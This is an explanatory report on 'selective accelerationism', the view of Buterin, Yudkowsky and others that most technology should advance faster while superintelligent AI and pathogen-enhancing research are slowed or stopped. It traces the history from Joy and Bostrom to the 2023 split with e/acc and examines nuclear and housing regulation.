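# Selective accelerationism: why some advocates of faster technology make exceptions of AI and gain-of-function research

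## What is selective accelerationism?

Selective accelerationism is the view that most technology should advance faster, while a few exceptions should advance slowly or not at all. The usual exceptions are superintelligent AI and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, expressed this view in an August 2025 essay on his website, *"I support it only if it's open source" should be a more common viewpoint*. He called himself very pro-technology and wrote that, if the only options were to go further or to stay put, he would push forward on "everything except for a very small list". His examples for the list were gain-of-function research, weapons and superintelligent AI.

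In this report, a selective accelerationist is someone who by default wants new technologies to come sooner, but makes a few exceptions for reasons specific to those technologies. Someone who wants AI slowed but has no opinion about reactors or drug trials does not fit, and neither does someone who makes exceptions for twenty fields. No movement uses the name, and the people it describes disagree about a good deal.

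Buterin framed his statement as a forced choice, and he gave the three items as examples, so his full list may be a little longer. He did not claim that every technology off the list is safe, only that the benefits, including much longer and healthier lives and greater prosperity, are much larger than the downsides, which he thinks often turn out to be overrated.

A more uncompromising version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligent AI. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the book's website, they answer no and say they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics (preserving the dead at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them), the augmentation of human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. If an invention endangers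 only customers who understand the danger, Yudkowsky and Soares would let those customers decide. They would even applaud London for burning coal on its way to industrial wealth, although the coal gave many Londoners lung cancer. They think superintelligent AI is different because it puts the whole human species at risk.

The coal example rules out reading selective accelerationists as cautious people who happen to like reactors, because a cautious person would not say that about coal. However, Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention pathogen research in that answer, so it is evidence only for the AI exception.

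Advocates can also care about how a technology arrives, not only how fast, and most of Buterin's essay is about this. He recommends that people who worry about radical technologies, such as life extension or human genetic enhancement, support them on condition that they are open source, meaning that anyone may inspect, copy and build on the design. He argues that openness widens access, lets people in poorer countries become producers as well as customers, makes it easier to check what a product does, and stops manufacturers from locking buyers in. He does not think it solves every problem, and notes that giving everyone nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality but almost certainly lead to billions of deaths.

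### Superintelligence, existential risk and dangerous biology

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is a much narrower category than AI. A selective accelerationist can consistently want more AI that analyzes medical scans or searches for new antibiotics while wanting nobody to build a superintelligence. The definition sets no numerical threshold, though, so two people who accept it can disagree about how close a given system is to superintelligence.

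An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A global dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if it killed few people. Much of the argument for making an exception of AI depends on this concept, because after an existential catastrophe nobody would be in a position to learn from the mistake.

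Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much of biology is dual-use. For example, knowing how a virus enters a human cell helps both someone designing a drug to block it and someone who wants a virus that enters more easily. The essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that it seems impossible to advance biology while keeping everyone ignorant of the specific facts a maker of pathogens would need. In its thought experiment, an evil scientist in 2026 wants an airborne pathogen that kills everyone it infects, but cannot make one because humanity does not yet understand enough biology. General progress in biology, whatever its purpose, brings him closer to making one.

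Selective accelerationists want biology to advance faster, but they want one part of it to stop. They cannot oppose all dual-use research, because that would mean stopping most of medicine too. They need a narrower category, and they usually name gain-of-function research.

The phrase "gain-of-function research" has two senses, and confusing them has caused many needless arguments. In the wide scientific sense, it covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property, such as inserting the human insulin gene into bacteria so that they produce insulin for diabetics. Nobody in this debate wants to stop that work. In the narrow sense, which this report uses from here on, it means experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or able to infect new hosts. Vaccine makers also adapt influenza strains to grow well in hens' eggs, and one could argue about whether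 that fits the narrow sense.

### Three other positions on the same questions

Buterin explained the disagreement with pictures in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In the optimists' picture, a bear is chasing a traveller along a single road that ends at a happy castle, so the traveller should go fast. The pessimists' picture also has a single road, but there is no bear and the castle is beside or behind the traveller, who should therefore stop walking. In Buterin's own picture the road forks, and both the traveller's speed and the choice of branch matter.

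The first picture fits effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that favours unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its launch to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, who now runs the computing company Extropic. The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from thermodynamics. It argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better ways of doing so. On this view, markets steer resources towards whatever proves useful, while regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system and cannot predict the effects of their interventions.

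The founders also cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In their paraphrase, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Regulation reduces variance, so they argue that it slows adaptation. This gives some support to letting many firms try many things, but less to rejecting exceptions for particular technologies. Selection requires some members of a population to survive when others fail, and a technology that might kill everyone at once could leave no survivors.

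The disagreement is also about values. The founders say they have no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence, and they expect minds to move to other materials to spread to the stars. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Most people who speak of existential risk would consider the replacement of humanity by machines a clear example of it.

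The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar views to a wider audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which lists Beff Jezos first among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Andreessen wants nuclear fission built at scale, followed by fusion, and wants human and machine intelligence to work together on new cures. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with most of this, but not with his position on AI. He holds that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He also differs from Buterin on weapons, at least in emphasis, because he wants America and its allies to be militarily strong and sees technology as the source of that strength.

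The second alternative is general precaution. Its best-known form, the precautionary principle, holds that when an activity may cause serious or irreversible harm, society should not wait for proof before acting against it. Stricter versions require whoever wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe. Andreessen calls the principle deeply immoral and says it was invented to prevent civilian nuclear power, though he cites no source for that history.

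The economist John Quiggin (2023), replying to the manifesto on his blog, applied the principle to AI. He was not convinced by the apocalyptic scenarios, but he had not seen a convincing argument that they cannot happen, and he also worried about smaller harms, such as large-scale fraud using cloned voices. He would therefore prefer, if possible, to slow development down and understand the consequences before they become irreversible. He denied that this made him a techno-pessimist. Quiggin and a selective accelerationist want much the same thing on AI, but Quiggin's rule would apply to any new technology whose dangers are poorly understood, and a selective accelerationist does not want such a general rule.

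People who hold the last position accept AI as it is and want ordinary regulation for it, like that for drugs and power stations. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, a 2025 editorial in the journal *Science*, is close to this position. It rejects acceleration without restraint and promotes "public interest AI", meaning progress that is fairer, more sustainable and subject to democratic control. People can care about whom AI serves and who can hold its makers to account without treating superintelligence as a special category.

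The table compares the four positions on four technologies. No single text covers every cell. Cells marked "implied" follow from the position's general principle, and someone who holds the position might well answer differently.

| Position | Nuclear power | New medicines | Pathogen enhancement | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective accelerationism | Faster | Faster | Slow or stop | Slow or stop |
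| Effective accelerationism | Faster | Faster, with the help of AI | No stated view in the founders' notes or Andreessen's manifesto | Faster |
| General precaution | Only as evidence of safety comes in (implied) | Only as evidence of safety comes in (implied) | Hold back (implied) | Slow down until the consequences are clearer |
| Ordinary regulation | Build under licence (implied) | Approve after trials (implied) | Allow under laboratory safety rules (implied) | Public accountability, as for other AI (implied) |

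We can't fill the gap in the second row by assuming that e/acc opposes limits on pathogen research as it opposes other limits. Its argument against regulation is an argument for markets, and governments pay for much of this research.

The first two rows have much in common in the columns for nuclear power and medicines, but they differ in the last column. That difference is still being debated. In April 2026, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between Buterin and Verdon on whether anyone can or should steer the progress of AI.

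### Not funding, slowing and banning

"Slow or stop", in the table, covers three demands that people often run together.

The mildest demand is that a funder should not pay for the work. A government agency or foundation ends its grants, but researchers can legally continue with other money. The effect depends on who else is willing to pay. Ending grants can nearly halt a field that depends on public money, but it would do very little to a company with many willing investors. This is one reason why the same demand means something different for virology and for AI.

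Slowing a technology delays work on it without making that work illegal. A regulator may require a licence, or a safety test before each larger step, or everyone may agree to a pause. People who ask for a delay should explain what it is for. Buterin writes that in a few cases it is important to slow a technology as much as possible until countermeasures exist, or until there is another way to reach the same goal. By that reasoning, the exception is temporary, at least in principle, and work on countermeasures helps end it sooner.

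A ban on the work needs someone to detect and punish breaches, which is hard to do. Buterin's essay gives the example of the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention but went on to run an extensive weapons programme, with work on anthrax, smallpox, plague and tularemia.

Buterin uses that story to question a popular approach, which is to leave a dangerous technology to a few trusted gatekeepers who would permit the good uses and block the bad ones. He doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist, and notes that militaries, which pursue many of the riskiest uses, have a poor record of restraining themselves. He suggests that if a technology seems tolerable only under tight control, it may be better not to pursue it at all and to invest in less risky alternatives.

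Buterin therefore makes at least two different demands in one short essay, slowing a technology until defences are ready and not pursuing it at all, and he does not say which applies to superintelligence. Including a technology on his list also does not commit him to a political campaign. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, he has said that his past donation to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, does not mean he agrees with its present political stance. He fears that large political efforts to regulate AI could backfire and lead to authoritarian government or a global backlash.

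## Who holds this view, and how did it arise?

The exceptions for AI and gain-of-function research grew out of a dispute over a much longer list of technologies. In the spring of 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. Joy was no technophobe. He had developed the vi text editor and the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and had helped design Sun's Sparc processor (The Register, 2000). His essay was about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of individual atoms) and robotics, and he worried most that these fields would produce things that copy themselves.

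Joy thought the new technologies were more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a government's resources. Accidents and abuses involving the newer technologies would be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups", he wrote in a passage quoted in a press report on the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy's website. Someone releasing a thing that copies itself also needs to make only a little of it.

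Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", giving up research too dangerous to pursue. It is harder to tell how much research he meant, because the broadest descriptions come from his opponents. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), took him to mean genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology, robotics and all the fields associated with them. On that reading, Joy would have given up much of what selective accelerationists now want sooner.

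### Kurzweil's narrower proposal

The most important reply for this history came from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) acknowledged the danger and said he had helped bring it to Joy's attention. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He also reported that he and Joy agreed that technology should keep advancing. They disagreed about how much of it to give up.

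Kurzweil thought bans on whole fields were far too broad. Abandoning biotechnology would mean telling people with cancer that nobody would develop bioengineered treatments for them because someone might one day misuse the same techniques. Abandoning nanotechnology was hardly possible because it consisted of many separate efforts to make things smaller, with no central project to close. He also expected such a ban to drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

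Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular applications but keeping the field. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, that nanotechnologists should not develop physical entities that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also favoured a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. If each machine must fetch its instructions from a secure central server, whoever runs the server can stop the copying.

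This is close to what selective accelerationists now ask of virologists, which is to stop making pathogens more dangerous but continue their other work. Kurzweil admitted, however, that the server arrangement is impossible in biology, at least until nanotechnology can replace DNA. A virus carries its own instructions, so safety depends on people not making or releasing dangerous pathogens.

Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as evidence that society can live with self-copying dangers. He estimated, without giving a source, that the damage they do is less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks, and he credited the defences that programmers had built. He granted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more vigorously to something lethal. That may be true, but his argument leaves out that programmers improved their defences by learning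 from one infection after another. An engineered plague might not give people the same chance to learn.

More was much harsher about Joy's plan. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he could not see how anyone would stop every company, government and hidden group from working on the new technologies. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought that forced relinquishment would lead to a frightening dystopia. Yet he allowed that Kurzweil's fine-grained version could reduce the dangers.

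Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, made an objection that applies to any list of technologies to forgo, however short. In excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. He asked how anyone could decide in advance which technologies to forgo if hindsight does not settle even that. (He also doubted that faster chips would make machines smarter, which now seems less convincing.) Cars are an unusually hard case, though, because their benefits and harms are both very large. Rejecting a technology that would kill everyone does not require such fine weighing, but it does require some idea of how likely that outcome is, and Dertouzos's doubt still has force on that question.

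None of Kurzweil's examples of things to give up concerned AI. He repeated Joy's worry that machines more intelligent than people might not remain friendly, but proposed no limit that AI researchers should observe. So in 2000 Joy wanted to hold back intelligent machines but seemed to want to hold back much else too, while Kurzweil wanted to give up only a few things, and superintelligence was not among them.

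### Bostrom gives the idea a name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the name. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he started from the premise that even with a ban, it is probably impossible to prevent somebody from developing a technology with large commercial potential. A few firms that violate a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals do limited damage, but a single violation of a ban on destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

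Governments and funders can affect how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible and to see more research on vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack.

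Bostrom did not oppose technology in general. He defined existential risk so that a permanent failure to develop technological civilisation counted as an existential disaster. But he made an exception for a machine that could build deadly nanobots. If some countries refused to join in controlling it, he thought others should try persuasion and pressure, and use force as a last resort. The controls would last only until reliable countermeasures existed. In 2025 Buterin also argued for delay to allow time for countermeasures, though he is much more afraid than Bostrom was of the power that enforcement requires.

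Bostrom's paper may surprise readers familiar with the present debate, because it lists superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He wrote that superintelligence had its own dangers, but that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway, and that it could help with other risks. It could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology so much that the dangerous interval between the first nanobots and an adequate defence would be short. He argued that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, since developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed a possible exception if it turned out to be important to reach superintelligence by "uploading", or copying human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

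Two decades later, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) went through this passage line by line in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. He doubted the argument about nanobots, because a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He suspected that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He also wondered how much of the change came from what people happened to be talking about. Around 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, and by 2024 the reverse was true.

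If Nielsen's suspicion is right, the present list of exceptions deserves less confidence than its defenders give it, because a careful author applied a similar principle in 2002 and reached a very different list. But the lists may differ because people have learned more about AI since then, and a list ought to change when the evidence does. Nielsen did not firmly take either side. He was coming to think it at least plausible that superintelligence would be essential for defence, and he found the prospect unsettling.

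### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became its best-known opponent, at the time wanted it as soon as possible. In May 2001 Bostrom announced a version of his paper on the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped that technology would overcome ageing and other human limits. Yudkowsky had been writing for much the same readers since his teens.

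Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced a web essay about the Singularity, by which he meant the arrival of minds smarter than human. He thought it futile to discuss what life would be like afterwards. For the time before it, he offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, and he meant this as a call to work. The following year, in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997), he credited Sandberg, a fellow member of the list, with a warning that the idea of the Singularity could lead to passivity. Yudkowsky had found it unbelievable that anyone could read about the Singularity and then sit back and wait for it. But a professor who liked his essay had responded by talking of retirement, and Yudkowsky used the title to concede that Sandberg was right.

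Yudkowsky himself responded with *The Plan to Singularity*, which set out a sequence of technologies that would lead to the Singularity. He wrote that he intended to spend his life making it real. By his account, much of the plan became obsolete after the Singularity Institute was created in July 2000.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* distinguishes the problem of creating a mind equal or superior to a human one from the question of whether creating it would benefit the world. He still wanted to build such a mind, but he now thought it would need a particular design to be benevolent, and he tried to describe one. The institute he co-founded, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began to focus on the risks of AI in 2005, according to The New Atlantis. By the time he and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wanted nobody to build superintelligence.

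Yudkowsky kept most of his other enthusiasms throughout. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he described a childhood in which scientists and engineers were the good side, and the other side had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine Yudkowsky read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which defended technology against predictions of famine and against people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. He wrote that he came to the problem of AI with something like an allergy to anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits.

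In 2008 he still thought the allergy had good grounds. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful medicines, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful ones. A reader objected that the comparison leaves out the fake remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never win approval. The objection is fair and makes the estimate a poor guide to whether drugs need approval at all, but it does less to weaken the narrower claim that approval takes too long.

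Yudkowsky also told a reader of that essay that he had noticed the danger of nanotechnology first and that of engineered plagues later. He thought neither nuclear weapons nor robotic weapons were likely to kill everyone. That standard explains much of his later list, since nuclear power stations are far less dangerous than nuclear weapons. He still wanted life extension. On his website, he summarises an essay on the subject by asking why the rule that life is good and death is bad should stop applying at some age.

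This history makes it hard to explain his opposition to superintelligence as a general fear of new technology. He changed his mind about the technology he had meant to spend his life on, while his views on reactors and medicines stayed much the same. This does not show that he is right about AI, and his critics can reasonably point out that he was once about as confident in the opposite view.

### The communities around the idea

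Two of the communities where this view is found formed partly around concern about the danger of AI. The rationalists are an internet community whose members try to reason well and correct their own biases. In 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, and the forum LessWrong grew out of it. The effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good, and many came to consider AI one of the most important problems.

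According to The New Atlantis, people in the technology industry supported this work for years without taking it very seriously, much as a rich financier might support the arts. Selective accelerationism combines concern about AI with support for faster progress in other technologies. An effective altruist who fears superintelligence may have no strong feelings about nuclear power, so belonging to that movement is not enough to show that someone holds both views.

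The progress movement took up a call for a "science of progress" that the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, made in a 2019 article in *The Atlantic*. This science would study how economic, technological, scientific and cultural advances have raised living standards. People in the movement want to clear institutional obstacles to clean energy, housing and scientific research. Someone in it almost certainly wants most technology to advance faster, but may or may not want AI slowed. Nielsen is one writer who wants society to enjoy the enormous benefits of technology while greatly reducing existential risk, though he describes his notes as rough and preliminary.

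The evidence that cryptocurrency developers hold this view comes mostly from Buterin. His reasons for making an exception of AI also differ from Yudkowsky's, since he worries a great deal about who would control a powerful AI. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik's latest blog post elaborates on his views regarding technological optimism* (2023) connects his caution about AI with the way Ethereum's developers work. They try, for instance, to keep any single codebase from running more than half of the network. Many programmers who have spent years avoiding central control of money would presumably dislike central control of superintelligence too. But some of them might conclude that everyone should have it, so this background does not lead to a single position on AI.

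### The split of 2023

These differences mattered little outside a few forums until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the possibilities of AI became obvious to the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than a thousand people signed at first, including AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque.

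In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI. This time the signatories included leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the companies building the most advanced systems, and senior executives of Google and Microsoft.

The New Atlantis contrasts this with how technologists used to behave. In the 1990s, when the United States treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, programmers fought for the right to share it. Open-source programmers refused to limit what others could do with their code. More recently, prominent technologists have asked for limits on their own work before it has done any demonstrable harm. The magazine suggests some unflattering reasons, such as a wish to win the favour of regulators or to feel important after a bad year for software startups. These are guesses about motives,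 and they cannot explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the dangers long before the AI industry was large enough to be worth capturing through regulation.

The effective accelerationists, whose movement was then about a year old, found their colleagues' caution strange and disheartening. They had chosen their name to mock effective altruism and called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. Well-known people including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, took an interest, and some sympathisers added "e/acc" to their names online. Even so, Guillaume Verdon and another founder, who posts as Bayeslord, said repeatedly that they supported work on making AI serve human welfare. Bayeslord said he wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose, but he called this work valuable "reliability engineering".

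Andreessen published his manifesto that October, and Buterin answered it at the end of November with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but wrote that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves special caution. The essay also introduced d/acc, his proposal to give priority to accelerating technologies that defend people and spread power. Readers in both camps received it fairly well, though some who wanted AI stopped thought that speeding up defences would not be enough unless dangerous technologies were also slowed.

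By the end of the year, people who called themselves friends of technology fell into three groups. Verdon and Andreessen wanted AI to advance faster, along with all other technology. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence stopped. Buterin wanted caution about AI but put most of his effort into building defences. The groups have not resolved their differences since, and Buterin and Verdon still disagreed when they debated in April 2026.

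### Are most critics of AI technology enthusiasts?

People who worry about AI often say that they are more favourable to technology than the average person. That is plainly true of Joy, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Buterin, who all built technology or argued for more of it, most of them before they became known for their warnings. But these four wrote long essays that others still read, and they may not be typical of the people who sign letters or join protests.

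In July 2023, Holly Elmore, an advocate of pausing AI, described a more mixed group. She wrote that some people in the debate are wary even of AI that goes well. They distrust social change in general and fear that more convenience and artificiality will alienate people from their humanity. Those closer to her own camp tended to think it wrong to interfere with technological progress. Elmore rejects both attitudes because she thinks "technology" is too broad a category to be good or bad as a whole. Her account is one campaigner's impression, and she gives no count of how many people hold each view. But she has little reason to invent allies who distrust technology, since they make her side easier to dismiss.

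The coalition also widened after ChatGPT made AI a public issue. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee known for warning about the harms of social media, was now on the same side as people who had spent years thinking about superintelligence. People can come to support a pause from either background, so we can't infer from the number of signatures on a pause letter how many signatories want more nuclear reactors.

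A survey could settle how many people in these communities make such exceptions, but no published one seems to have included the right questions. Researchers would have to ask the same people whether they want nuclear power, new medicines, pathogen enhancement and superintelligence to come faster or slower, then compare their answers with the general public's. The nearest thing is an informal Twitter poll of effective accelerationists, mentioned in The New Atlantis, in which respondents split about evenly between left and right. The respondents chose themselves and the poll was about politics, so it doesn't show how many people make exceptions.

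One reader replied to Elmore that being in favour of technology except for AI is a fairly idiosyncratic position, because it does not match the standard ideologies or political divisions. Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether AI is an exception. Another reader thought the existential risk from AI was far too high and supported careful regulation, but he refused to call AI an exception to the rule that technology is good, because in the most probable case it might turn out to be the best technology ever.

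If the position is as unusual as the first reader thought, its holders can't achieve much politically on their own. They need people who distrust technology more generally to help them slow AI, and people like Andreessen, who also want faster AI development, to help them build reactors or speed up drug approval.

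## Which technologies do advocates want faster?

The people described so far want most technologies to come sooner, but they have different favourites. In *Are you anti-technology?*, Yudkowsky and Soares name nuclear energy, cryonics, the augmentation of human intelligence and human challenge trials. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in a 2023 essay for nuclear power, lighter review of medical research and more housing. Buterin wants longer lives and most biotechnology, and in *d/acc* (2025) he also praises solar power, batteries and brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter mostly about AI, founded Balsa Research, a policy group that began with shipping and works on housing and environmental review, which also delays energy projects.

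Much of the technology that advocates want faster already exists. People have long known how to build reactors, apartment blocks and cargo ships, and the advocates mainly want permission to build more of them. Life extension and human enhancement, however, still need discoveries that nobody has made. Repealing a bad law might therefore help housing a great deal within a few years, but it would not by itself produce a drug against ageing.

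The advocates also attach different conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares look first at who bears the risk, while Buterin cares more about who ends up with power. He dislikes "smart home" devices, for example, because he doesn't want to stream his personal life to Google or Apple for the convenience of voice-controlled lights. He likes solar panels and batteries partly because they make people less dependent on a central supplier, an advantage no one claims for large reactors.

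### Nuclear power

Advocates of nuclear power usually begin with its safety record. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is about as much as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
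| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | about 18 |
| Gas | about 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure is based on 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants generated from 1965 to 2021. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths came from the strain of the evacuation, not radiation. Some estimates of the cancers that Chernobyl will eventually cause are far higher than 433. But even if Chernobyl kills 60,000 people, the nuclear rate rises only to about 0.64, less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

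The figures for fossil fuels are probably too low. They come from a 2007 study of European power plants, which have better pollution controls than most, and more recent research finds that air pollution is more harmful than scientists thought at the time. Our World in Data calculates that the true global rates could be four to nine times higher, which would put coal at 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour.

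This record comes from a strictly regulated industry, so we can't use it to estimate how many people loosely regulated reactors would kill. It does suggest room for some loosening, because the nuclear death rate could rise a hundredfold before it matched that of gas. Alexander accepts that building reactors at full speed might have caused one or two more accidents like Chernobyl, but thinks it would have saved tens of thousands of people a year from diseases caused by pollution. On these figures, the benefit would outweigh the harm. He adds that it would have ended global warming, which is too strong, since cars, steelworks and farms also warm the climate.

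American utilities nevertheless stopped ordering reactors. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Nuclear power's share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. The essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over in 1975 and, it argues, tightened the rules until new plants no longer made economic sense.

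Licensing could raise costs in several ways. Under rules dating from 1956, a company first obtained a permit to build a plant, then applied for a licence to run it after much of the work was done. If the regulator changed its requirements in the meantime, the company had to redesign the plant and sometimes tear out finished work. It also paid interest during the delay. For example, a hypothetical company that had borrowed $5 billion at 8% a year would owe about $6.3 billion after three years of delay.

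Radiation rules added to the pressure. They require operators to keep doses as low as they reasonably can, not just below a fixed limit. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what the operator can afford. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Alexander quotes, describes the resulting attitude as a belief that any reactor cheap enough to compete can't yet be safe enough. That is a caricature of the written rules, but they do fail to set a clear point at which a plant is safe enough.

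It is harder to say how much of the cost comes from regulation. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Regulation can also raise soft costs, because inspections and paperwork need supervisors, so NRC rules may be responsible for some of that increase too. Even so, the study makes it seem unlikely that regulation explains the whole rise in costs.

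The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia provide similar evidence. Their owners received a combined licence to build and operate them in 2012, under a procedure the NRC had created to avoid the problem with the old two-stage process. The reactors were still finished about seven years late and cost more than twice their original budget. The builders had started before they finished the detailed design, and factories delivered faulty parts. The United States had also hardly built a reactor for thirty years, so few people there knew how to build one, and regulation may be partly to blame for that shortage too.

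Others dispute what caused the strict rules. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for the failure to build nuclear reactors widely. Techdirt's *Moving Fast And Breaking Things Is The Opposite Of Tech Optimism* (2023) replies that he has this backwards and that the excessive caution had its own causes. If the public demanded tight rules because it didn't trust the industry, loosening them carelessly could lead to an accident and then even tighter rules.

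The United States is now testing the advocates' explanation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to weigh safety concerns against nuclear energy's benefits to the economy and national security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the new rules must set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, including an 18-month limit on decisions about licences to build and operate reactors.

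In March 2026 the commission finished Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989, according to the NRC. The framework is meant to suit many kinds of reactor. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and the cost of an application to fall by perhaps half. Another NRC rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), loosened the requirements for licensing hearings from 15 May. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that in March the commission had 21 proposed rules published or due by July, was preparing six more final rules, and expected to meet its deadline of 23 November.

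Trump's order also set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, declined to forecast whether the country was on track and said only that the licensing frameworks would be ready when companies applied, according to Power Magazine. His caution was sensible, because an application costs little compared with a reactor. Halving the application's price won't make nuclear power cheap unless faster and more predictable reviews also shorten construction, and nobody will know for some years whether they do.

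### Housing and shipping

Alexander makes a similar complaint about housing. Cities review new buildings for their effects on the environment, local culture and equality, and each review aims to prevent some harm. He argues that together the reviews have made homes so scarce that middle-class people struggle to pay rent and poorer people end up homeless.

Liscow (2025), writing from outside the movement, offers some support for this in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*. He says the National Environmental Policy Act contributes significantly to the slow pace and high cost of building American infrastructure. The law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and opponents can sue if they think a study is inadequate. Liscow would limit the lawsuits but give the public a larger part in planning at the start. His report is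 about large infrastructure, not apartment blocks, which mostly depend on local rules, so it supports the energy part of Mowshowitz's programme better than the housing part.

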